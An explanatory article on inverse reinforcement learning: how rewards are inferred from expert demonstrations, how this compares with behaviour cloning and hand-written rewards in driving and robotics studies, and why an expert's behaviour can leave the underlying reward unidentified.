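Because the driver is inconsistent and takes A 27% of the time, the program can estimate how much more A costs than B. If the driver always took B, the program could infer only that A costs more, and the fitted costs would grow without limit as it raised the probability of B toward 100%.

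### From two trips to a city

A city has too many possible routes to list, so Ziebart and colleagues work backwards from the destination, calculating at each junction the combined weight of all the routes that continue from there. These sums give the probability of each turn. The program then works forwards from the start to calculate the expected number of times each road is used under the model, and uses these numbers to calculate the model's feature totals.

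They tried it on GPS recordings from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, with 22 features for things such as road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn. The program learned one set of weights for all drivers and destinations from about a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the routes of the other 7,403.

| Method | Distance shared with the real route | Trips predicted at least 90% correctly |
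|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Junction-by-junction probabilities | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum entropy model performed best on both measures. The differences are modest, since assuming only that taxi drivers want to save time already achieves most of the same performance. But the learned weights included details that a designer might not have thought of, such as a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds per road segment, which disfavours routes made up of many short streets.

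This method suits roads because a driver who turns left ends up on the left-hand road. For tasks whose outcomes are partly random, Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour. This approximation fails badly for the lorry. It weights an action by the average of *e* to the power of the reward over everything that might follow. A crash, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance, adds almost nothing to this average whether the penalty is 1,000 or 10,000, so the model predicts nearly the same amount of overtaking for both.

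A later version, maximum causal entropy, averages over chance outcomes before applying the exponential, so a penalty of 10,000 lowers the expected return from overtaking by 9 and makes overtaking much less likely. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) stresses that the model can accommodate any set of demonstrations, even ones that no sensible reward would make optimal. This matters because people often behave suboptimally in complex tasks.

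Bayesian methods estimate a probability for every possible reward instead of choosing one. After only the first trip in the route example, they would still treat all three rows of the table as possible. This represents the uncertainty more faithfully, but the *Primer* notes that nobody had made it work beyond fairly simple environments, whereas methods based on causal entropy had scaled to much larger ones.

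### Replacing the list of features

All of the methods so far rely on a person to list what might matter. Abbeel and Ng pointed out that a separate feature for every combination of state and action would avoid this, because such features can express any reward. But the number of demonstrations their theorem requires grows with the number of features. On the grid, one feature for each square would mean 16,384 features instead of 64.

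One compromise was to have a program assemble the features. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compared such a method with Abbeel and Ng's on a simulated highway, using a law-abiding expert and an "outlaw". It showed the learned policies on a stretch of road not used in training. It also discusses a competing method that starts with a weighted sum of the given features, then trains classifiers on those features to create new ones.

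A neural network can replace the weighted sum. It takes in the raw description of a state and outputs the state's reward, so it can learn which combinations of measurements matter. The maximum entropy correction stays almost unchanged. Training raises the network's output for states where the expert spends more time than the model predicts and lowers it for states where the expert spends less. The Gradient mentions early examples that used convolutional networks, which are best known for processing images.

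The remaining problem is *Z*(*θ*), the sum over all trajectories, which a program can't compute exactly for a robot arm whose joint angles vary continuously. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe guided cost learning as the extension to continuous tasks with unknown transition probabilities. This method estimates the sum from a sample of trajectories, and trains a policy alongside the reward so that the sample contains plausible behaviour.

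Adversarial training takes this idea further. It sets two networks against each other:

1. The learner's policy acts in a simulator and produces trajectories.
2. A second network, the discriminator, trains to tell the learner's steps from the expert's.
3. The policy trains by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for steps that the discriminator attributes to the expert.
4. The cycle repeats until the discriminator can do no better than guess.

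This works like Abbeel and Ng's loop. The discriminator finds a score on which the expert still does better than the learner, and the policy then improves on that score. But the two networks take turns making small updates, so the program doesn't have to solve a complete reinforcement learning problem in every round. Nobody has to supply features or a table of transition probabilities, either.

The driver in the earlier example takes route B 73% of the time. If the learner currently takes it half the time, the best possible discriminator assigns a trip on B a probability of 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.5), or 59%, of having come from the expert, and a trip on A a probability of 35%. With the logarithm of the odds as the reward, B has a reward of +0.38 and A has a reward of −0.62, so the learner shifts towards B. Once the learner takes B 73% of the time, the discriminator outputs 50% for both routes and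 both rewards are zero.

That is fine for copying the driver, but it leaves behind a reward of zero everywhere, which is no use for training anything else. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning fixes this by building the learner's own policy *π* into the discriminator:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

Only *f* is left to learn, and it has to account for the expert's behaviour whatever the learner is doing. In this example, *f* converges to the logarithm of the expert's probabilities, which is −0.31 for B and −1.31 for A. The difference is 1, the same gap in cost that the maximum entropy method gave.

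Training two networks against each other can be slow and unstable. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, presents an adversarial method that removes the separate policy optimisation in step 3, which is convenient for someone who only wants the behaviour.

### What people still have to supply

People still have to choose who demonstrates the task and what the recordings contain. A neural network can find new uses for the recorded measurements but can't make up for missing ones. According to Arora and Doshi, the classic methods assume that the state is fully visible and that the possible actions and transition probabilities are known. Adversarial methods replace the transition probabilities with a simulator, which someone also has to build.

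People also choose the assumption that connects reward to behaviour and the form of the reward, even if they choose that form only by designing a network. The exponential formula is convenient, but taxi drivers may not follow it.

Rawat and Rust add that researchers often treat the discount as known. The assumed value can greatly change the inferred reward. In the lorry example, raising the discount from 0.9 to 0.99 makes open road further ahead count for more, and the lowest crash penalty that explains always staying behind rises from 4,990 to 49,900.

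## How have inferred rewards compared with written ones and with direct copying?

Inferring a reward is more work than behaviour cloning. The traditional reason for doing it anyway is that small errors in a cloned policy can add up over a long task.

### How a copied driver gets lost

Suppose a cloned driver drifts slightly to the left of where the expert would be. The expert never made this mistake, so the recordings don't show how to correct it. If the clone then steers wrongly, it ends up in a situation even less like those in the recordings.

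A short calculation gives the worst case. Say a drive lasts 100 steps and earns up to 1 per step, and in the states the expert visits, the clone picks a different action one time in 1,000. The chance of at least one mistake during the drive is at most 100 × 0.001, or 10%. A mistake can cost at most the whole return of 100, so the expected loss is at most

$$0.001 \times 100 \times 100 = 10.$$

The number of steps appears twice because a longer drive offers more chances to go wrong and more to lose. A drive of 200 steps could lose 40, four times as much. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, credit Ross and Bagnell with showing in 2010 that losses can grow this fast, even in a task with only three states.

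Many mistakes are less serious. If one wrong action followed by expert driving never adds more than 1 to the total loss, the bound falls to 0.001 × 100 × 1 = 0.1. But this bound requires an error rate of 0.001 in the states the learner reaches, which the expert's recordings may not cover. DAgger, a method from 2011, collects the missing data by letting the learner drive and asking the expert what to do in each state it reaches. The expert has to stay available throughout training, which can be expensive or impossible.

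An inferred reward can avoid this. The learner practises in a simulator, makes its own mistakes, and uses the reward to find out which corrections work. The expert isn't needed again, but the estimated reward has to be sensible in states the expert never visited.

### Can copying avoid the problem?

Foster and his co-authors showed that long tasks don't have to be so hard on behaviour cloning. They analysed cloning with the log loss, which many practitioners already use. For each recorded step, the model pays a penalty of log(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the expert's action. A probability of 50% costs 0.69 and one of 99% costs 0.01. Under conditions listed below, the clone's expected return falls short of the expert's by at most

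$$\frac{8R \log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where *R* is the largest possible return, |Π| is the number of policies the model could have learned, *n* is the number of demonstrations, and *δ* is the chance that the guarantee fails.

The number of steps doesn't appear in the bound. For a task that gives a reward of 1 for success and nothing otherwise, with 1,000 candidate policies, about 850 demonstrations are enough to be 95% sure of losing no more than 0.1, whether the task lasts 100 steps or 10,000. If the reward comes at every step, the maximum total reward *R* grows with the length of the task, so doubling the length doubles the possible loss instead of quadrupling it.

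The proof compares whole trajectories. The clone and the expert follow the same path until they first disagree, so the loss is at most *R* times the chance that they ever disagree. If this chance is 0.1% for an entire 100-step drive, the loss is at most 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, even if the first mistake ruins the rest of the drive. The older calculation, which started from an error rate of 0.1% *per step*, is still correct. Foster and colleagues added a guarantee about the whole drive that doesn't weaken as the drive gets longer.

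The guarantee has four conditions:

- The model trains with the log loss.
- The expert's own policy is among the candidates.
- The model uses the same parameters at every step. With a separate policy for each step, the loss can again grow with the square of the length.
- The expert always does the same thing in the same state.

Neural networks usually meet the first and third conditions. People often fail the fourth, like the driver who took route B 73% of the time. If the expert is inconsistent and there is a reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length. Fewer extra demonstrations are needed if the inconsistency has little effect on the return, as when a driver alternates between two equally good routes. The second condition may not hold whenever the expert reacts to something the recordings leave out.

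In experiments with a simulated two-legged walker and the Atari game BeamRider, the clone's loss did not grow with the length of the task. The experts were programs trained by reinforcement learning, which are probably easier for a network to copy than a person is. Foster and his co-authors accept that cloning is likely to be unstable in practice, and think existing theory is too coarse to explain why. Still, their result means that a task's length alone isn't enough reason to infer a reward.

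### Robots, helicopters and routes

Early field tests of inferred rewards look impressive but include few comparisons. Lecture slides on Abbeel and Ng's method describe a car that learned to navigate parking lots. Its reward traded off the path's curvature and smoothness, the distance to obstacles and how well the car lined up with the lot's main directions. A driver demonstrated in one lot, the program estimated the weight of each factor, and a planner used those weights in a different lot. Separate demonstrations produced a tidy driving style, a sloppy one and one that allowed reversing.

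The same slides cover a four-legged robot from 2008 that had to cross rough ground. Demonstrating every footstep would have been tedious, so the teacher gave simpler advice. After the robot walked across a fairly easy board with evenly spaced steps, the teacher marked the best foothold near each step, about 20 in all, and the best path for the body. The program used these labels to estimate weights for 25 features, and the robot then planned its way across terrain it had not trained on, including stairs.

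A third project taught an autonomous helicopter to perform flips and other aerobatics from a human pilot's flights. The slides call all this work "previously unsolved", which suggests that other approaches had struggled. But they show the resulting behaviour without failure rates or results for any other method, so it is possible that an engineer who spent a week adjusting the robot's 25 weights would have done as well.

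Ziebart and colleagues trained a program on taxi recordings, and it predicted the drivers' routes modestly better than assuming they took the fastest one. That assumption is equivalent to a written reward with a single term, travel time, which nobody had tuned. A designer might have narrowed the gap by adding penalties for turns and small streets.

The largest test was in Google Maps. Rawat and Rust report that Barnes and colleagues (2024) used 110 million trips to estimate a reward with 360 million parameters. The reward reflects how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. It improved the quality of recommended routes worldwide by 16–24%, which shows that inference can work at this scale. But Rawat and Rust don't describe the earlier system, so it isn't clear how much of the gain a better hand-written reward could have achieved.

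| Test | Comparison reported | Tuned written reward included? |
|---|---|---|
| Parking lots | None in the slides | No |
| Four-legged robot | None in the slides | No |
| Helicopter aerobatics | None in the slides | No |
| Taxi routes | Fastest route, and other methods that learned from the drivers | No |
| Google Maps | Improvement of 16–24% over an unnamed baseline | Not stated |

### Driving without a human example

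The strongest evidence for written rewards comes from Gigaflow, the simulator in which cars trained by driving among copies of themselves. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on three driving benchmarks without training it on any of them. It beat the best earlier system on all three, even though each of those systems was built or trained specifically for its benchmark.

One of the benchmarks, Waymax, starts from recordings of real traffic. In 44,097 short scenes, the Gigaflow car had 187 collisions. Cusumano-Towner and his co-authors reviewed all of them and judged that only five were both the car's fault and avoidable. In most of the others, the car was touching something when the scene began, or another car drove into it. A formula controlled the other cars' speed, so the test doesn't show how people would have reacted.

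Gigaflow also gives each simulated car its own random reward weights for collisions, red lights, comfort and so on, and the policy takes these weights as an input. The policy therefore learns a range of driving styles, and someone can change the style later without retraining it. They still have to work out which weights are right, but trying a new set takes much less computation.

The benchmarks don't provide a single set of weights either. CARLA penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan doesn't penalise running a red light but does penalise hard braking. Cusumano-Towner and his co-authors also note that they worked only in simulation and largely left out perceiving the road through sensors.

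Others have found the result hard to repeat. Sisask and colleagues trained smaller policies in the same style, and their driving scores on one set of CARLA routes were about 30, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. The team also tested these policies in 63 scenes where one car approached a junction on the main road and another approached from a side road with a give-way line. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road gave way 59% of the time. Hiding the line changed who gave way in only one scene. In another test, a pedestrian was already walking across a crossing, and the car drove across in front of them 15% of the time.

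The reward didn't cover giving way, and Sisask and his co-authors had not found a general method for detecting automatically whether a car had done so. They suggest learning such behaviour from human driving instead.

Training for longer may not fix this. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) compared a reward for reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road with a more complex one that added comfort and lane position. Training for 100 billion steps did not by itself close the gap between driving among copies of the same policy and driving among cars that follow a standard traffic formula. According to the paper, Gigaflow's random weights help solve this problem because they expose each car to many styles of driving.

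Work on written rewards continues. *SHRED* (2026) trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians together, with separate rewards for each and no demonstrations. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapts a policy to a new city through self-play on a simulated map of the streets. The paper describes keeping the driving human-like as a key challenge for self-play.

### Comparing the methods on the same streets

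*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) compared four main approaches on the same recordings of more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco: behaviour cloning, adversarial imitation, reinforcement learning on a written reward, and a mixture of cloning and the written reward. Adversarial imitation is the closest of these to inferring a reward, although it may not produce a reusable one.

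The mixture maximises

$$\text{expected return on the written reward} + \lambda \times \text{log-probability of the recorded actions}.$$

Both terms guide the policy in situations the recordings cover, but elsewhere it relies mainly on the reward. Somebody has to choose *λ*, the number that sets the balance between the two terms.

The written reward covered only safety. It was zero as long as the car stayed at least a metre from other vehicles and from the edge of the road, and became negative as the car got closer. The table shows results after training on the most difficult tenth of the scenes. A failure is a collision or leaving the road.

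| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered relative to the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Adversarial imitation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Written reward only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Cloning plus written reward | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, the mixture had 38% fewer failures than adversarial imitation. Across all scenes, however, adversarial imitation had slightly fewer failures and covered more distance. The simple safety reward was therefore most useful in rare, dangerous situations with few good examples.

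The figures for the written reward alone are weak evidence of what a good driving reward could achieve, because it had no term for progress. A car parked in an empty lane would have scored zero, the highest possible score. Lu and colleagues meant the reward to supplement imitation. When they added a small progress reward to the mixture of the two, the car got much further without a large increase in failures, but a large progress reward made it less safe.

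Lu and his co-authors also examined 40 failures from each of the two best methods. Adversarial imitation clipped other objects 16 times and left the road 8 times, compared with 8 and 2 for the mixture. They suspect that adversarial imitation was penalised too little for a slight scrape when the drive otherwise looked human. The mixture crashed 7 times after a bad lane change, while adversarial imitation had no such crashes. In 15 of the mixture's failures, it was hit by a car that was replaying a recording and so couldn't react to a change in the traffic.

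### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, asked how much human driving such a mixture needs. Their simple written reward gave +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. They first cloned a policy from a small amount of human driving. They then trained a new policy by self-play on the written reward, with a penalty whenever its action probabilities moved away from the clone's.

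In the San Francisco study, the imitation term applied only to recorded states. In this study, the clone influences the new policy in every state the policy reaches, including states where the clone's predictions are unreliable. This could have passed the clone's errors on to the new policies, but they did much better than the clones that guided them.

Cornelisse and her co-authors tested the policies on 10,000 new scenes in which the other road users replayed recorded human movements. For comparison, they tested an imitation method that included some practice in a simulator but no written reward.

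| Training | Human driving used | Collisions where the car was at fault | Left the road | Reached the goal without any collision or leaving the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 16.8% | 37.9% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |
| Written reward | None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Written reward plus clone | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Written reward plus clone | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
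| Written reward plus clone | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Using half an hour of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, to less than half the rate for imitation with 52 days of data. But the overall success rate barely changed, because the car also left the road more often. With only ten minutes of data, overall success fell.

The remaining collisions were also milder. The share of at-fault collisions that changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3% without human data to 2.0% with it. Serious injuries become much more likely above that level. The cars trained with human data also kept longer gaps and gave way more often at junctions. They were slower, taking an average of 64 steps to finish a scene instead of 38. Most people are content to arrive on time, but discounting gives a learner a reason to arrive as early as possible.

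These results support adding demonstrations to a written reward, but they don't support inferring a reward, because the human data went into a cloned policy. *SPACeR* comes a little closer to inferring one. It trains a large model on recorded driving and uses the model's score for how humanlike an action is as an extra reward during self-play. Its results were competitive with the best imitation methods. But it also combines human data with a written reward, so it doesn't compare a reward learned from demonstrations with a carefully tuned written one. None of these driving studies from 2025 and 2026 does.

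### Scores and working hours

The choice of score affects which method looks best. The taxi study measured agreement with taxi drivers, which favours a program that learned from them. In San Francisco, a failure was a collision or leaving the road, the two events that the written reward discouraged. Cornelisse and colleagues counted a scene as a success if the car reached its goal without either event, which is almost exactly the behaviour their written reward encouraged.

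The order changed when the measure was how closely the driving resembled recorded human driving. Imitation scored 0.755, the policy with half an hour of human data 0.725, and the policy with none 0.680. Someone who wants realistic traffic for a simulator might choose imitation, while a passenger would probably care more about collisions.

Most of the studies also rely on simulated scenes lasting around ten seconds, often with other cars that can't react. Such short scenes are a weak test of whether a copied policy will drift off course over a long drive.

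Expert effort is even harder to compare. Cornelisse and her co-authors say their method replaces a laborious design problem with about an hour of data collection. They contrast this with Gigaflow's nine individually tuned reward terms, but nobody reports how long that tuning took. The half hour also leaves out some of the human contribution, because Waymo's recordings supplied the maps, starting positions and destinations for the simulated practice.

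The amount of data can also be a poor measure of effort. The four-legged robot needed only about 20 marked footholds and a body path, but someone also had to come up with 25 features. The taxi drivers supplied over 100,000 miles of demonstrations with almost no extra work, because they were driving for a living anyway. None of these studies ran a fair test, which would give one group of experts a few hours to tune a reward and another group the same time to demonstrate the task, then score both results by a measure that neither method had trained on.

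## What can an expert's behaviour fail to reveal?

With enough recordings, a program can learn almost exactly what an expert does in each situation. But the reward behind that behaviour may still be unknown, sometimes for reasons that more recordings of the same kind would not fix.

### Two drivers on a dry road

Ng and Russell found that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any driver's behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that the same is true of any constant reward in a task that never ends. A program can exclude such rewards, but a wrong reward that looks sensible is harder to rule out.

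Take two drivers who come up behind the slow lorry. One fears crashes. The other doesn't mind crashing but dislikes the act of overtaking.

| | Fears crashes | Dislikes overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per step behind the lorry | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reward per step on open road | 1 | 1 |
| Charge for each attempt to overtake | 0 | 0.9 |
| Penalty for a crash | 1,000 | 0 |
| Value of following | 5 | 5 |
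| Value of overtaking on a dry road | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Value of overtaking in the rain | 0.4 | 8.5 |

Suppose one driver loses 1,000 points for a crash, which would come one step after overtaking, and another loses a fixed 0.9 points for each overtake. On a dry road, where the chance of a crash is 1 in 1,000, the first driver's expected loss is also 0.9 points after discounting by 0.9 for the delay. Watching them drive only in dry weather therefore can't distinguish their rewards. In the rain, the chance of a crash rises to 1 in 100, so the first driver hangs back while the second still overtakes.

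These rewards differ by what researchers call a potential-based term. Attach any number Φ(*s*), the potential, to each state, and change the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where *s*′ is the next state. Along a trajectory the extra terms cancel:

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Every trajectory from the same starting state gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

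In the lorry example, the potential is −1,000 for Crashed and zero elsewhere. It moves the crash penalty one step earlier, where it becomes a penalty of 900 for any attempt to overtake that ends in a crash. If the reward can depend on the next state, this penalty applies ten times as often in the rain, and neither driver tries to overtake. But many methods learn a reward that depends only on the state and the action. Such a reward can include only the average penalty, which is 0.9 on a dry road and doesn't change when the road gets wet. Rawat and Rust state the general result that rewards of this kind can predict the same behaviour in one environment and different behaviour in another.

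Letting the reward depend on the next state doesn't solve the problem, because behaviour reveals only the average reward over the possible next states. A penalty of 900 for one attempt in 1,000 and a penalty of 0.9 for every attempt produce identical driving on a dry road. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that wherever the transition probabilities change, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can have any average under the new probabilities.

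Cao and colleagues counted how much is missing. With *n* states and *k* actions, a reward on states and actions has *nk* numbers. The expert's policy supplies only *n*(*k* − 1), because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves *n* numbers free, one per state, and these turn out to be the values of the states. If the expert follows the causal entropy model, then for any list of values *v* that anyone cares to write down, exactly one reward fits:

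$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

Here *π* is the expert's policy, *T* gives the transition probabilities and *λ* is the amount of randomness in the expert's choices. Setting every value to zero leaves only the first term, so the more likely the expert is to take an action, the more the expert is assumed to like it. Rawat and Rust note that this trivial estimate fits the behaviour perfectly. But it is useless for predicting what the expert would do anywhere else.

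An expert who always takes the best action reveals even less, as the route example showed. Recordings also provide little information about places the expert avoids. If a good driver never enters a certain street, the reward for being there could be almost any value too low to make turning into it worthwhile.

### What a second environment adds

This ambiguity doesn't matter if the learner will work in the same environment as the expert and only needs the best policy. Skalse and colleagues showed that, in this case, every reward consistent with the expert's behaviour leads to the same best policies, given unlimited data and a correct model of the expert. They exclude the zero reward by assuming that an expert with several equally good actions sometimes takes each of them. The ambiguity may therefore never cause trouble for a robot that repeats one job in one factory, but a car that learns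 in summer and drives in winter needs more information.

The obvious remedy is to watch the driver in the rain too. Cao and his co-authors proved that two sets of behaviour are enough to identify the reward up to a constant if the expert has the same reward in both and the transition probabilities or discounts differ in the right way. Their condition concerns a set of linear equations with one equation for each state-action pair but only two unknowns per state, so it is usually met when the actions are varied. If the two environments are nearly alike, though, small errors in estimating the policies can become large errors in the reward.

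*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives exact conditions for identifying a reward from experts in two and three environments. Rawat and Rust add that a reward can transfer even when it isn't fully identified, if the environments differ in sufficiently independent ways. A learner that can choose the environments does better still. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes a method that recovers as much of the reward as theory allows, using a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically. Motorway drivers meet some of this variety in rain, ice, roadworks and unfamiliar cars, though nobody can change the physics of a motorway at will.

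Another remedy is to fix part of the reward in advance. Rawat and Rust explain that if someone knows the reward for one action in every state, the expert's behaviour determines the rest. They describe a study of people who read serialised fiction. Readers can always stop, and the researchers set the reward for stopping at zero. But if the assumed reward is wrong, the estimate still fits the behaviour perfectly, and the error shows up only in predictions about new conditions.

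Some experimental evidence supports transfer. Rawat and Rust report a test that disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged ant after training. A policy from ordinary adversarial imitation failed completely, but the ant learned a new way to crawl when given a reward from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. That method trains a separate potential term to absorb whatever depends on the old environment. The proof that this works assumes that transitions are deterministic and that the reward depends only on the state. It therefore does not cover a dislike of changing lanes, which depends on the action.

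When researchers know the true reward, they can also measure how close an estimate came. *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Gleave, 2022) introduced a distance between rewards that leaves out differences with no effect on the best policy. Rewards that are close by this measure lead to policies with similar returns, even under different transition probabilities.

### Was it a preference or a mistake?

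So far the experts have been good at getting what they want. Real ones sometimes get it wrong, and researchers often allow for this with a version of the exponential formula for single actions:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/\sigma}}.$$

The expert's choices depend only on the ratio *Q*(*s*, *a*)/*σ*, where *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected return after taking action *a* in state *s* and *σ* is the amount of randomness in those choices. The driver in the earlier example took route B 73% of the time, and the maximum entropy method inferred that route A's return was 1 unit lower. A gap of 10 units with ten times the randomness would also produce 73%.

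This is harmless for one driver whose randomness is constant, because multiplying all the rewards by ten leaves the best route unchanged. It causes trouble when the randomness varies. Suppose the same driver takes B only 60% of the time at night. The preference for B may have shrunk from 1 unit to about 0.4, or it may be unchanged and the driver is tired and 2.5 times as random. Both explanations fit the choices. The scale also matters when adding a hand-written crash penalty to an inferred reward, since the two have to be in the same units.

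Random slips are the easy case, and people also make the same mistakes over and over. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward combined with a planner, meaning whatever process turns the reward into actions, biases included. Someone who overtakes the lorry could be:

- a driver who wants open road and plans well
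- a driver who wants to avoid open road and reliably does the opposite of what would achieve this
- a driver who wants nothing and overtakes regardless

All of these agree on how the expert will behave on both wet and dry roads, so observing a second environment doesn't help tell them apart. In fact, for any reward, some planner would turn it into the observed behaviour.

Mindermann and Armstrong argue that choosing the simplest explanation makes the problem worse. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation. Any explanation has to reproduce the driver's policy, so it can't be much shorter than a description of that policy. An explanation in which the driver wants nothing is hardly longer than this description. An explanation in which the driver fails perfectly is the sensible one with two minus signs added, one on the reward and one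 on the planner. A sensible explanation also has to specify which of the driver's actions are mistakes. The policy doesn't contain this information, so including it makes the program longer.

The argument isn't fully formal, because program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is very short. Mindermann and Armstrong restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages. I still find the conclusion convincing, since no ordinary language would have a built-in shorthand for the sensible explanation.

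Hardly anyone would seriously believe that the driver is failing perfectly at what they are trying to do. Mindermann and Armstrong acknowledge that people often agree on when somebody is being irrational, and infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond the behaviour they observe. A program needs some of the same assumptions, and it can't get them by observing more behaviour.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes a similar case in a post on the Alignment Forum. He imagines a program with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. He thinks that working out a reasonable approximation to what the person wants would still be a wide-open problem. Better prediction can't help because the table already predicts perfectly. The program would need a way to separate behaviour worth keeping from behaviour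 worth correcting, and he doubts that a description of human error would be any easier to write than a complete description of human behaviour.

### Putting a limit on the mistakes

These arguments are much weaker if we assume that an expert makes only certain kinds of error. Christiano accepts that simple models of error are good enough in narrow domains where people behave more or less rationally, and suggests that driving from one place to another may be one. Other researchers have modelled particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and estimated them together with the person's preferences.

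A recent method needs only a limit on how badly each demonstrator does. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume several imperfect demonstrators and a number *ε* for each. A reward *r* stays in the running only if, for every demonstrator *k*,

$$\text{best possible return under } r \;-\; \text{return of demonstrator } k \text{ under } r \;\le\; \epsilon_k.$$

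Each new demonstrator can rule out more rewards, but cannot make a rejected reward possible again. If the limits are tight enough, they also rule out the driver who always does the opposite of what they want, because that driver would fall far short of their best return.

Kim and his co-authors tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that move the player elsewhere. In one version, each new demonstrator knew how to use one more portal than the last. In the other, each demonstrator knew about only one portal and ignored the rest. The figures show how far the policy that is best under the true reward falls short of the highest possible return under the learned reward, so zero is ideal.

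| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Limits on error | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one different portal | Limits on error | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The results in the bottom half of the table are more impressive because none of those demonstrators was close to optimal. Of the 20 demonstrators, 19 ignored any given portal. The maximum entropy method fits one reward to the pooled data and tends to favour common behaviour, which here means ignoring the portal. When each demonstrator has a separate limit, a reward that treats the one informed choice as a serious mistake can put that demonstrator over the limit, however many others chose differently.

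The method also worked on a small language model that learned to do arithmetic with five tools. Each of five demonstrators could use only one tool and made dummy calls to the others. The learned score ranked the correct answer above a near miss 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. Maximum entropy averaged 32%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

Somebody still has to set limits on how far each demonstrator falls short under the true reward, which nobody knows. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking the results. A constant reward satisfies every limit, so they also need an example of behaviour that is clearly worse than the demonstrations. The mistakes in these tests were also tidy ones that the researchers had built in. Still, judging that a driver is at most slightly worse than ideal is much easier than working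 out a full theory of the driver's biases.

### When the model of the expert is wrong

Any assumption about experts will be wrong in some cases. The machine learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans describe a simulation of someone with nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. The task takes 1 unit of effort, and finishing it brings an unknown reward that shrinks slightly with each day of delay. A perfectly rational person would either start at once or never do it, but the simulated person puts it off until the last possible day.

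One program estimated how much a woman cared about a paper she was putting off writing. It modelled her choices as rational with some randomness, and after six days it gave a very high probability that she didn't care about the paper. When she wrote it, the estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because the program now attributed the whole episode to randomness. Another program allowed for the possibility that she gave too much weight to the present, and it never gave a high probability that she didn't care. Adding that one bias to the model was enough here, but someone had to know which bias to add.

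False beliefs cause similar errors. A person who walks to a café without knowing that it has closed may look like someone who enjoys walking. In the lorry example, a driver who always hangs back on a dry road has a crash penalty above 4,990 if they know the true risk. If they wrongly believe that the risk is 1 in 100, a penalty of 500 explains the same behaviour. Rawat and Rust note that economists often deal with this by assuming that people's beliefs are correct. When the reward is known, researchers can instead infer beliefs from behaviour. One study assumed that professional tennis players want to win the game, and used this to infer what they believe about their own serves.

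A model can predict an expert's behaviour accurately and still be wrong about the expert's goal. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model with the right goal but a few small mistakes about how the person plans could easily score lower, and a program that selects for accuracy would then choose the wrong model. If a short cut to the goal appeared, that model would wrongly predict that the person would keep doing the boring task.

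*The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* argues that the case for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), or inferring a reward from behaviour, depends on how much errors in the model of people affect the inferred reward. If a slightly wrong model leads to a slightly wrong reward, IRL is promising because records of behaviour are plentiful. If slight errors can ruin the result, the post says "we should probably give up on IRL".

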